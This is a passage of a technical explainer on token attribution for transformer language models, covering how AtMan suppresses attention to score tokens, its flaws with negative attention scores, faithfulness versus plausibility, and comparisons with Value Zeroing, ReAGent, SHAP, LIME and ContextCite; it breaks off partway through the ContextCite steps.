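# AtMan and other token attribution methods for transformers: how they work, what they cost and how faithful they are

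## Token attribution and the parts of a transformer it relies on

Token attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a language model by scoring how much each token of the prompt contributed to it. A token is the unit of text a model processes, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. AtMan, short for "attention manipulation", is one such technique. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *ATMAN* for generative transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. One of their examples is the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", with "fries" as the continuation to explain. An attribution that gives "burgers" the top score fits common sense. It is harder to establish whether the score also reflects what the model computed, and most of the arguments about these methods concern this question.

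Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines the most common form of token attribution as a vector of real numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) for an input of n tokens, where aᵢ estimates how important token i was to the prediction. These scores depend on the target, which is the output token or tokens whose prediction they explain. For the same prompt, the scores should differ if the target is "salad" instead of "fries".

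Researchers also choose what to measure about the target token: its probability, its logit (the raw number the model assigns before converting it to a probability), or the difference between two logits. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference to explain why a model favours one form of a verb over the other. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains why researchers use such contrasts. A token can be likely both because it suits the grammar and because it suits the meaning, and scores for that token alone mix the two reasons.

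Answers are usually longer than one token, so the user of an attribution method has to decide which tokens can receive a score. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three options. For a single target token, the scores can cover both the prompt and the words generated so far, or they can cover only the prompt, with the generated words held fixed. In the third option, the target is a whole generated span and the scores cover only the prompt. The same method can produce different scores for the same answer depending on this choice. In this report, the target is a single token until the discussion of long answers.

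A token attribution scores the words in the input to show where an answer came from, but it does not describe the steps the model took to produce the answer. Researchers who want those steps look for circuits, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as subsets of a model's components that interact to solve a task. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) did this for three models that answer questions about a passage. They overwrote chosen components with values from a corrupted prompt and measured the probability of the answer. When the model was copying its answer from the passage, overwriting about ten attention heads (explained below) pushed that probability below 5 per cent on average. When the model was answering from memory, they had to overwrite more than thirty heads to get a comparable effect.

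A list of scores for single tokens also can't show how tokens combine. In Sun's fact-checking example, the claim and the evidence both mention "Rodney", and the match between the two mentions supports the verdict. A method can give each "Rodney" a high score, but the scores don't record the match.

### From the prompt to the next token

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, from a learned table. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer for machine translation. That model used vectors of 512 numbers and added information about each token's position. A transformer keeps one vector per position and updates all of them layer by layer. In a language model that generates text, the vector at the last position determines the next token.

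Attention is the step that moves information between positions. The model multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors too. To update a given position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position it may draw on, and divides by the square root of the query's length. The result is the attention score, which measures how well query and key match, and it can be negative. (The division is there to keep the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the next step into a region where it barely responds to small changes.)

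That next step is the softmax. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, which turns any row of scores into positive attention weights that add up to one. Take a query that may draw on three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and −1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| e to the power of the score | 7.389 | 2.718 | 0.368 |
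| Attention weight | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |

The middle row sums to 10.475, and 7.389 / 10.475 is 0.705. The output for this position is 0.705 times the first value vector, plus 0.259 times the second, plus 0.035 times the third.

Token 3 has a negative score but still gets a positive weight. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 3, 2 and 0 would produce the same weights. Because the weights sum to 1, lowering any one score raises the weights of the other two tokens, even though their scores haven't changed.

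A model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens, so it applies a causal mask. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. If token 3 came after the query's position, its score would be minus infinity and the weights would become 0.731, 0.269 and 0. Setting the score to zero would not work, because e to the power of 0 is 1. Token 3 would get a weight of 0.090, more than twice its weight at a score of −1.

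Because of the mask, the first token of a prompt can affect the vectors at every later position, while the last token can affect only its own. Encoder models, which process a finished text, usually have no such mask, so every position can draw on every other. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that most attribution methods were designed for encoder models and rely on linear approximations that don't capture how left-to-right generation works.

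The row above belongs to one attention head. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices, and the model stacks many layers. The encoder of the original transformer, a small model by present standards, had six layers of eight heads, which produce 48 tables of weights for one input. The attention weight of "burgers" therefore depends on the layer, the head and the position of the query. Weights in later layers are harder to interpret, because the vector at "and" may by then contain a good deal of information from "burgers", so a large weight on "and" may reflect the influence of "burgers".

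After the attention step, each layer has a feed-forward block, a small network that processes every position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector they work on instead of replacing it, and the path that carries the old vector past each step is called a skip connection. Ferrando and colleagues therefore write the final vector as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every attention head and feed-forward block. So the last token of the prompt has a route to the output that passes through no attention weight.

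The model multiplies the vector at the last position by a final matrix to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The usual measure of how well the model predicts a target token is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the token's probability. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. For "fries" after the burger prompt, Deiseroth and colleagues report a cross-entropy of 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18 per cent if the logarithm is natural. If the target has several tokens, one can add or average their cross-entropies.

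The steps described so far make up the forward pass. The backward pass starts from a single output number, such as the target's logit or its cross-entropy, and works back through the layers to the embeddings. At each intermediate value, it uses the chain rule to compute how fast the output number would change if that value changed slightly. Training uses these rates, called gradients, to adjust the model, but attribution methods can use them without changing it. Computing the gradients requires the intermediate values from the forward pass, so those have to stay in memory.

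### Perturbing, reading attention and backpropagating

Perturbation methods change part of the input or the computation, run the model again and use the change in the output as the score. AtMan is a perturbation method that changes the attention paid to a token. Attention-based methods combine the attention weights from an ordinary forward pass into one score per token. Backpropagation methods pass either a gradient or a share of the output value back from the target to the embeddings.

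Using a gradient to estimate the effect of a change and recomputing the output can give different answers, even on the example row. The gradient of the first weight with respect to its own score is 0.705 × (1 − 0.705), or about 0.208. If the score drops from 2 to 0, a linear estimate from that gradient puts the weight at about 0.29, while recomputing the softmax gives 0.24. The gap is small for one softmax, but a transformer chains many of them, with other nonlinear steps in between, so the gaps may not stay small.

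### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against choosing between methods that disagree by whose highlights look right. It separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Both terms are now standard. A token attribution is plausible to the extent that it matches the words people would mark as important, and faithful to the extent that it matches what the output depended on.

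An attribution can be plausible without being faithful when a model answers from memory, meaning from what training stored in its parameters. Suppose the prompt contains a passage with the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", followed by a question about the capital of Germany. A person asked to mark the evidence would mark that sentence. But the model may not have used the passage, and would then have written "Berlin" without it. In that case, an attribution that highlights the sentence is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful attribution would presumably give its highest scores to "capital" and "Germany" in the question, though a reader might well find it less convincing.

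*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the Berlin case to discuss the citations that models attach to their answers. It uses the term post-rationalization for when a model already has the answer and then cites a document that happens to agree. In its experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful in this way. That figure does not carry over to token attribution, because a citation is text that the model generates, not a score computed from the model. But token attribution can have the same problem. Basu and colleagues found that certain attention heads reliably point to the place in a passage that an answer came from, but that these heads also put high weights on the answer tokens in the passage when the model is answering from memory. Using those weights as an attribution would therefore give the right result when the answer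 came from the passage and the wrong one when it came from memory.

Berlin is an awkward test case because memory and passage supply the same word, so we can't tell from the output whether the model used one or both. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using passages that contradict what the model has stored. Asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, the model answers "Newport" from memory, while the passage places the club in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara" when given the passage, the word must have come from the passage, and a faithful attribution has to rank the passage's tokens high.

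Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in assessing faithfulness. People mark what a model *should* have relied on, but an explanation method also has to work when the model is wrong. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions than they would without the system, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Sun therefore counts utility as a quality separate from the other two.

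Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation much simpler than the model leaves something out, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. The same method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

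## How AtMan suppresses one token and scores its effect

AtMan scores a token by reducing the model's attention to it and measuring how much worse the model then predicts the target. It is a leave-one-out method, meaning it perturbs one token at a time. It changes the attention scores inside the model, before the softmax, and leaves the prompt unchanged.

### The steps

For a prompt of n tokens and a chosen target, Deiseroth and colleagues proceed as follows:

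1. Run the model on the prompt and record the target's cross-entropy.
2. Choose a token i and run the model again. This time, in every head of every layer, multiply all attention scores for token i's key by 1 − f before applying the causal mask and the softmax.
3. Record the target's cross-entropy in this second run.
4. Subtract the first cross-entropy from the second. The difference is token i's score.
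5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other tokens.

The attention scores of one head form a table with a row for each query and a column for each key. Step 2 changes column i, which holds the scores between token i's key and every query. (The subscripts in the paper's formula literally refer to row i, but the text says column.) The suppression factor f is 0.9, so the step multiplies each score in the column by 0.1. It doesn't change the value vectors directly.

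The procedure takes n + 1 forward passes and no backward pass. Each pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the same passes used to explain "fries" also give the scores for "salad" or any other single-token target at that position.

In the burger example, "fries" starts with a cross-entropy of 1.72. Deiseroth and colleagues give 14.2 as the highest "score", for "burgers", but this is almost certainly the cross-entropy after "burgers" is suppressed, not the difference. The first version of their paper, from January 2023, lists 14.2 in a column headed "cross entropy", together with the 1.72 of the unmodified prompt. The score for "burgers" is therefore 14.2 − 1.72 = 12.48. With natural logarithms, suppressing "burgers" reduces the probability of "fries" from about 18 per cent to about one in 1.5 million.

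The column's values for the other five words are all between 0.89 and 2.29. Two are below 1.72, so suppressing those words made "fries" more likely and their scores are negative.

A negative score can show that a word made the completion less likely. *Explainability*, a documentation page from Aleph Alpha, the German company where AtMan originated, includes an example in which "French" contributes most to the completion "cheese". After a small change to the prompt, the completion is "pizza", and "programmer", "favourite" and "food" have positive scores. "French" still has the largest influence, but its score is now negative.

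AtMan can give the last token of the prompt a low score even when the prediction depends on it. In the burger prompt, "fries" would be a strange next word without "and". But only the last position can attend to "and", so suppressing it changes a single entry in each head's attention table, and the skip connections still carry its embedding to the output. This matters little when the user only wants to know which part of a passage an answer came from, because the prompt then usually ends with the question.

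Suppressing a position also differs from suppressing a token. In later layers, the vector at the position of "burgers" has taken in information from "eat" and "likes", so reducing attention to that position also reduces access to that information. In the first version of their paper, Deiseroth and colleagues say they follow the common assumption that the model processes the relevant information about a token mainly at that token's own position.

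AtMan applies the suppression in every layer. When it was restricted to a single layer, the scores matched the objects in images less well, although layers in the second half of the model had more effect than earlier ones. The AtMan paper tentatively suggests that the suppression needs a "critical mass" because of the skip connections. If only one layer suppresses a token, the other layers can still use its information.

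### Amplifying a token and steering the output

If the factor f is negative, 1 − f is greater than 1 and the multiplication enlarges the scores, which Deiseroth and colleagues call amplification. The model can continue generating text with the modified attention, so the same operation can also steer its output.

In one example prompt, Lucas likes soccer and math and has been working on something for the last few years. The unmodified model continues with "my degree in computer science". With "soccer" amplified, the continuation is "the soccer field for the past 2 years", and with "math" amplified it is "math and science". Suppressing either word leads to continuations about a project or a game of his own. Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* has a clearer example, in which Lucas likes soccer and basketball and the model writes that he will play soccer today. With "soccer" suppressed,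 the model writes that he plays basketball with his friends.

These examples are relevant to attribution because AtMan's score is meant to measure the same shift in the output. They suggest that the manipulation changes what the model writes and that the text can still be fluent. But they are a few chosen cases, and a shift in the expected direction doesn't show whether the scores rank the tokens correctly.

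### Negative attention scores

Multiplying a number by 0.1 moves it towards zero. This lowers a positive attention score but raises a negative one. The row with scores 2, 1 and −1 shows what happens when AtMan suppresses each of its tokens in turn:

| Suppressed token | Weight before | After multiplying its score by 0.1 | After adding log(0.1) to its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (score 2) | 0.705 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
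| Token 2 (score 1) | 0.259 | 0.125 | 0.034 |
| Token 3 (score −1) | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

For tokens 1 and 2, the multiplication works as intended. For token 3, it raises the score from −1 to −0.1 and more than doubles the weight. The effect is larger for more negative scores. If token 3 had a score of −5, suppression would raise its weight from about 0.0007 to about 0.057. Amplification has the opposite fault, since doubling the score of −1 lowers the weight from 0.035 to 0.013.

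A further problem is that adding the same number to every score in a row, which makes no difference in the unmodified model, changes what the multiplication does. All three rows below start with the same weights:

| Scores | Weight of token 1 before | After multiplying its score by 0.1 | After adding log(0.1) to its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −1 | 0.705 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 0.705 | 0.139 | 0.193 |
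| −1, −2, −4 | 0.705 | 0.855 | 0.193 |

In the last row, suppression *raises* the weight of the token that already had the most attention. AtMan multiplies the scores in all heads and layers at once, so a token's final score may combine the effects of heads that now attend to it less and heads that now attend to it more. The distortion in the attributions depends on how common negative scores are in a given model, which Deiseroth and colleagues do not report. If most scores are positive, the method would behave roughly as described.

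### The log-additive variant

The last column of both tables shows a simple remedy. Adding log(0.1), which is about −2.3, lowers every score by the same amount whatever its sign. Since e to the power of (s + log 0.1) equals 0.1 times e to the power of s, this cuts the token's term in the softmax to a tenth. If the weight was w and the fraction to keep is c, the new weight is

c·w / (1 − (1 − c)·w)

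For c below 1, this is smaller than w (unless w is 0 or 1) and depends only on w. The other tokens share the freed weight in proportion to their original weights.

Deiseroth and colleagues derive this variant differently in an appendix. They point out that a score of zero still receives weight in the softmax, so suppressing a token should mean subtracting from its score instead of multiplying it. Their formula adds log(f), so f is the fraction that remains, whereas in the main method it is the fraction removed. They found that the variant worked "more naturally in principle" but fitted poorly with the extension that also suppresses similar tokens, and they didn't adopt it. In their comparison on images, it slightly improved the results when they suppressed single tokens but slightly worsened them when they suppressed similar tokens as well.

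Aleph Alpha's software uses the log-additive form by default. It adds the logarithm of a "control factor" to the attention scores, according to Aleph Alpha's *Source code for aleph_alpha_client.explanation*, part of the program that customers use to send requests. The factor is 0.1 by default. According to Aleph Alpha's *Explanation*, the service's reference page, values below 1 suppress a token and values above 1 amplify it. The service applies the factor to similar tokens only if the user sets a threshold for them, so the default combines the log-additive form with single-token suppression, the pairing that did slightly better in the appendix.

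The software also offers a multiplicative option that differs from the paper's formula. It subtracts the minimum score from every score before multiplying. (The documentation has two minus signs in a row here, presumably a typo for one.) The row 2, 1, −1 becomes 3, 2, 0. With no negative scores left, a factor below 1 can no longer raise a token's weight, but it also can't lower the weight of the lowest-scoring token, whose score is now zero.

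*AtManRL* (2026) later adapted the additive approach to reinforcement learning. It trains an additive attention mask to find which tokens in a model's written reasoning are crucial to a correct answer, then rewards the model for reasoning that influences the answer. It learns the mask instead of using the leave-one-out procedure, but it still relies on the idea that changing the attention to a token can reveal whether the output depends on it.

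### Is the "mask" in the parameter sweep a mask?

Deiseroth and colleagues tried a range of settings on a sample of photographs in which people had marked the objects, and chose f = 0.9 because its scores agreed best with those marks. They kept this value for all their experiments, including those on text. Agreement with people's marks is a test of plausibility, so there is no particular reason why the same value should also give the most faithful scores for text.

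AtMan reports that the row labelled "mask" in the sweep always did worse than its subtler suppression of several tokens at once, and takes this as evidence that masking tokens entirely is too crude. But the caption describes the row as multiplying by 1 − f, which cannot mask a token, because even at f = 1 the attention score falls only to zero and masking requires minus infinity.

If the code follows the caption, the "mask" row at f = 0.9 is AtMan without the suppression of similar tokens. The corresponding row in the first version of the paper is labeled "None", which fits this reading. The sweep would then support suppressing similar tokens together, but it wouldn't show whether weakening a token works better than masking it.

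### The argument from influence functions

Deiseroth and colleagues derive AtMan's score from influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. An influence function estimates how a model's loss on some input would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. This avoids having to retrain the model.

The derivation starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the size of a small perturbation. It approximates this derivative by the difference between the original model's loss and that of a hypothetical model trained without the perturbed item. Finally, it replaces the hypothetical model with the original model under suppressed attention.

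The argument fails as a derivation at the last replacement. Removing "burgers" from the training data would produce a different model that might not have learned what burgers are or that people eat them with fries. AtMan leaves the parameters unchanged and reduces the model's access to one word of the current prompt. The argument doesn't connect these two changes, and there is no obvious reason they should affect the loss similarly. A model could have learned about fries entirely from other texts and still depend heavily on the word "burgers" in this prompt.

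A difference approximates a derivative only for small changes, and f = 0.9 isn't small. The actual derivative at f = 0 is minus the sum, over all attention scores in column i, of each score times the gradient of the loss with respect to that score. One backward pass would give this derivative for all tokens at once. AtMan instead recomputes the output, so it correctly measures the effect of its large step but doesn't estimate the derivative.

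AtMan's score for a token is the loss with that token suppressed minus the loss without suppression. This difference is well defined and measures how much the prediction depends on attention to the token when all the others are present. That justifies AtMan as much as it justifies any other leave-one-out method, with no need for influence functions. But because the score's meaning comes entirely from the intervention, interpreting it requires knowing exactly what suppression removes.

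### Other ways to take a token away

There are several ways to remove a token's contribution, and they don't measure the same thing. Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues proposed in 2023, leaves the attention weights alone and sets the token's value vector to zero. ReAGent, by Zhao and Shan (2024), replaces tokens with other words that are likely in the same context. One can also delete the token from the prompt, or keep it there and mask all attention to it. For a row with scores 2, 1 and −1, the interventions on token 1 have the following effects:

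| Intervention on token 1 | Weights of tokens 1, 2 and 3 | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | Nothing |
| AtMan, multiplying by 0.1 | 0.284, 0.631, 0.085 | Nothing in the prompt |
| AtMan, adding log(0.1) | 0.193, 0.711, 0.096 | Nothing in the prompt |
| Masking | 0, 0.881, 0.119 | Nothing in the prompt |
| Value Zeroing | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | The first value vector is zero |
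| Deletion | Only tokens 2 and 3 remain | Later tokens move up one position |
| Replacement | Depends on the new word | The new word brings its own key and value |

Deletion is the easiest method to understand, but it can leave a broken sentence. Without "burgers", the prompt is "Ben likes to eat and", so a rise in the loss for "fries" may come from the missing word or from the damaged grammar.

Masking is closer to deletion than it looks. Suppose that no other position can draw on "burgers" in any head or layer. Then all the other positions compute exactly what they would have computed if the word were absent and its place in the sequence were empty. The only difference from deletion is that the words after it keep their positions. (The equivalence fails for the last token, because the model reads its prediction from that position. And a mask has to leave the first token's attention to itself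 alone, since the causal mask gives that token nothing else to draw on.)

With Value Zeroing, the head still gives token 1 a weight of 0.705, but token 1 now adds nothing to the output. The other two tokens keep their original weights, which sum to only 0.295, so the output will usually be much smaller than normal. AtMan avoids this because its weights still sum to one and the value vectors stay intact. Value Zeroing also has a different purpose. Mohebbi and colleagues apply it within a layer and measure how far the vector at another position moves, which gives a table of how strongly each token affects each other token. Getting scores for a target such as "fries" requires combining the tables across layers, and even then the scores don't depend on the target.

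ReAGent comes closest to keeping the prompt natural. It replaces randomly chosen sets of tokens with words that a second language model proposes, measures how far the probability of the target falls, and updates the tokens' scores over many rounds. It stops when the highest-scoring tokens are enough to keep the target among the model's top candidates. ReAGent only needs the output probabilities, whereas AtMan needs access to the attention scores to change them.

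A replacement adds information as well as removing it. If the second model replaces "burgers" with "sandwiches", "fries" may remain a likely continuation, so "burgers" gets a low score. If it substitutes "cereal", the loss rises both because "burgers" is gone and because "cereal" makes other continuations more likely. Trying several replacements makes the score depend less on any single one. The score still measures how much it matters that this word is "burgers" instead of some plausible alternative, not how much the model gained from having a word there.

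All these methods can also miss a token whose information occurs elsewhere in the prompt, as long as they remove only that one token.

### Does AtMan avoid unnatural inputs?

A model can behave erratically on inputs unlike those in its training data. If a method perturbs the prompt into such an input, the change in the output may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the importance of the missing token. Deiseroth and colleagues claim that AtMan doesn't introduce this kind of distribution shift because it leaves the value vectors unchanged.

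AtMan leaves the input sentence or image intact. In the first layer, each head still produces an ordinary weighted average of the same value vectors as before. But from the second layer on, the value vectors are computed from vectors that the suppression has already altered. Each layer applies the suppression again, so the vectors that reach the later layers may be unlike any that the model produces from real text.

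The stated reason for the claim also doesn't support it. Masking leaves the value vectors unchanged too, yet for every token but the last it has the same effect as deleting the token and leaving a gap. The log-additive form of AtMan approaches this mask as its factor goes to zero, so at 0.1 it partly deletes the token. The multiplicative form can instead make heads attend to tokens they would otherwise almost ignore, which in general no edit of the prompt would do.

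The burger example gives some reason to doubt that suppression only removes what "burgers" contributed. With "burgers" suppressed, the cross-entropy for "fries" is 14.2. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a cross-entropy of 10.8, so "fries" has become less likely than it would be under an even guess. Without "burgers", the sentence is still about something Ben likes to eat, and it would be odd for that to make fries so unlikely. This is only one example, though, and some words in ordinary text also fall below an even guess.

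The steering examples suggest the opposite, since a model whose internal vectors made no sense would probably not write fluent sentences about basketball. Both kinds of evidence are thin. AtMan keeps the *prompt* natural, but whether the computation also stays natural has to be tested, and the answer probably varies with the model, the token and the form of suppression.

### AtMan in a product

Aleph Alpha offers AtMan in its PhariaInference product. In early 2026, the documentation described it as both the method for explaining outputs and a way to steer them. Users can ask for scores by token, word, sentence or paragraph. By default, the service tries to divide the prompt so that it produces about 30 scores, which for a long document usually means one per sentence. It can also return absolute or squared scores, but these hide whether a word supported the target or counted against it, as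 "French" did in the pizza example.

Aleph Alpha's documentation recommends using the scores to detect hallucinations, meaning plausible but made-up or incorrect statements. In its example, the model answers from world knowledge and the passage in the prompt contributes nothing to the answer, which the company treats as a sign of hallucination. A low score for the passage is a reason to check whether the answer came from it, but it isn't evidence that the answer is wrong, since a model can correctly name Berlin as the capital of Germany from memory.

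## Redundant tokens and methods that suppress several at once

Suppose a passage states in two places that Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara, and the model answers "Ankara". For simplicity, let the output be 1 if the model can use at least one of the two mentions and 0 otherwise. Removing the first mention leaves the output at 1 because the second is still there, so the first mention's leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0. The second mention scores 0 for the same reason. Every token in the passage therefore scores 0, even though the answer came from the passage.

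The zeros are correct in one sense, since neither mention was necessary. But a user who follows Aleph Alpha's advice and treats a low score for the passage as a warning sign would distrust an answer because the passage states it twice.

Removing both mentions lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the pair scores 1. Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players, split this credit between the mentions. The method starts with neither mention, adds them one at a time, and averages the change each makes over every possible order. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5.

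Giving each sentence half the score seems fair, but two sentences also get half each when the model needs both to answer. For example, one sentence might say that Newport County shares its headquarters with its owner, and another that the owner is in Ankara.

| | Either item is enough | Both items are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
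| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out distinguishes cases where either item is enough from cases where both are needed, but its scores add up to zero in the first and twice the right total in the second. Shapley values always add up to the right total, but they don't show whether the items are redundant or both needed.

Joint removal requires knowing which tokens to remove together. A prompt of 150 tokens has 11,175 pairs and 551,300 triples, which is too many to try. AtMan estimates which tokens belong together from their embeddings. LIME, SHAP and ContextCite instead remove many random groups and fit the scores to the model's resulting outputs.

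### Suppressing similar tokens together

Deiseroth and colleagues call their remedy correlated token suppression. For each token they want to score, they compute the cosine similarity s between its input embedding and that of every other token. (This is the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length 1, so it lies between −1 and 1.) If s is at least a threshold κ, which they set to 0.7, they multiply the other token's attention scores by

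(1 − f) + f(1 − s)

which simplifies to 1 − f·s. Tokens below the threshold keep their scores. With f = 0.9, the multipliers are:

| Similarity s | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Below 0.7 | 1 |

The token itself has a similarity of 1, so its multiplier is 0.1, as in single-token suppression. A neighbour just below the threshold keeps its full score, while one just above it keeps only 37 per cent. The threshold also excludes negative similarities, which would push the multiplier above 1 and amplify the other token. AtMan computes the similarities once, from the input embeddings, and uses the same multipliers in every layer. Grouping adds no forward passes.

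Redundancy is most obvious in images, because the model treats each patch of a picture as a token and an object usually covers several patches. The AtMan paper illustrates this with a photograph of a panda. Deiseroth and colleagues compare how the loss for "panda" changes when they suppress one patch alone, the same patch with its similar neighbours, and an unrelated patch with its own neighbours. The unrelated patch is a useful control, since the loss could also rise because the model sees less of the picture. They show the maps with and without the neighbours to argue that grouping improves the attribution, but one picture can't establish that.

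They also compared the two versions on a larger set of photographs, where correlated suppression agreed better with the objects people had marked. Suppressing single patches identified the object only occasionally and often picked out a patch at the edge. The comparison covers only images, so it doesn't show that grouping helps with text.

Grouping doesn't make up for suppressing in too few layers, since the single-layer version of AtMan did worse even though it also grouped similar tokens. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried grouping tokens by the similarity of their queries and keys in each layer, and by the similarity of their embeddings from other models. The first results were promising but worse than those with the input embeddings.

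### What grouping hides

If two tokens have identical embeddings, AtMan performs the same intervention for both and gives them the same score. In the Ankara example, both mentions would score close to 1 instead of 0 if the suppression is strong enough. This correctly shows that the answer depends on the name. But suppose the model had used only the second mention and could not have used the first instead. Single-token suppression would have given scores of 0 and 1, while correlated suppression would still give 1 and 1. In an image, twenty nearly identical patches of fur would all get about the same score, even if the model relied on only three of them.

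The scores also count the same effect repeatedly, so adding them up over a region exaggerates its influence.

Similar embeddings are only a rough sign of redundancy. Deiseroth and colleagues say cosine similarity works mainly because the image encoder in these experiments learned its embeddings with a contrastive loss, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. A language model's word embeddings aren't trained this way. "Ankara" and "the Turkish capital" would supply the same answer, but their tokens may well fall below the similarity threshold. "Soccer" and "basketball" could pass it, even though they lead to different continuations in the prompt about Lucas. For text, Deiseroth and colleagues suggest computing the similarities with a separate embedding model such as BERT, but they don't test this.

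One could run AtMan twice, suppressing each token alone and then together with its neighbours, which would take roughly twice the compute. A token that scores low alone but high with its neighbours is probably redundant, while one that scores high in both runs contributes something its neighbours can't replace.

### Suppressing a chunk of text

A simpler option for text is to suppress a whole chunk at once. Deiseroth and colleagues tried this on an employment contract of around 500 tokens. They split it at full stops, commas, line breaks and the word "and" into about 50 chunks, so they needed about 50 forward passes instead of 500.

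The AtMan paper reports that the method highlighted the right chunks for the hourly wage and for the date, even though the prompt requested a different date format from the contract's. For the target "United States", it highlighted the clause about the laws of Michigan. The paper also reports that AtMan wasn't misled by a question about how many wheels a bike has, which the contract doesn't mention. Four questions about one document illustrate the idea more than they test it.

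Chunking handles redundancy within a chunk but not between chunks. If the two mentions of Ankara are in different sentences, suppressing one sentence at a time still gives both a score of 0. Chunks of different lengths are also hard to compare, because a long chunk can score higher just because it contains more text.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Sampling methods don't need to guess the groups in advance. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses Shapley values as attributions. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are present. For a prompt of n tokens, the score of token i is

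φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The second bracket is what token i adds to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attribution that satisfies three conditions. The scores plus a constant for the empty input must add up to the output being explained, absent features must score zero, and a token's score must not fall if the model changes so that the token adds at least as much to every set as before. This result, often cited as a reason to prefer SHAP, takes v(S) as given, but v(S) depends on which of the methods in the previous section is used to remove tokens. Deleting tokens and replacing them will generally produce different Shapley values for the same prompt,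 and both satisfy the conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out that the correctness of the estimates depends on how one defines v.

The exact formula requires an output for every subset. That is 64 for the six-word burger prompt, but over a billion for 30 tokens. Lundberg and Lee therefore introduced Kernel SHAP, which evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression. The regression predicts the output from which tokens are present, and the fitted coefficients are the scores. A subset that keeps k of the n tokens gets the weight

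(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of size k. With n = 10, a subset of one token or of nine has a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014, which is 70 times less. The formula gives the empty and the full prompt infinite weight, so in practice the regression has to match those two outputs exactly. With these weights and all subsets, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. With a sample, they are estimates.

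### LIME

LIME is older, and its regression has the same form. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove random words from a text, record the model's output each time and give more weight to versions that resemble the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the cosine distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. They limit the explanation to K words, chosen with the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to zero. They then score the chosen words with an ordinary least-squares fit.

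When tokens are redundant, their scores depend on how a method weights the altered prompts. Kernel SHAP gives nearly empty prompts as much weight as nearly complete ones, while LIME gives more weight to the nearly complete ones. In the Ankara example, only the versions without either mention show that the mentions matter. The less weight LIME gives those versions, the closer its scores come to the zeros that leave-one-out produces. An early version of the SHAP paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), also found that LIME's usual weights and the Shapley weights divide the credit for non-linear effects quite differently.

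LIME handles exact repetitions well, at least in its original form. It represents a text as a bag of words, so removing "Ankara" removes every occurrence at once. Like correlated suppression in AtMan, this cannot show which occurrence the model used.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the approach to long passages and generated answers. Their method usually scores sentences instead of tokens:

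1. Delete a random selection of sentences from the passage, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Compute the probability p that the model would still generate the original answer, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). Unlike a probability, this number has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear regression better.
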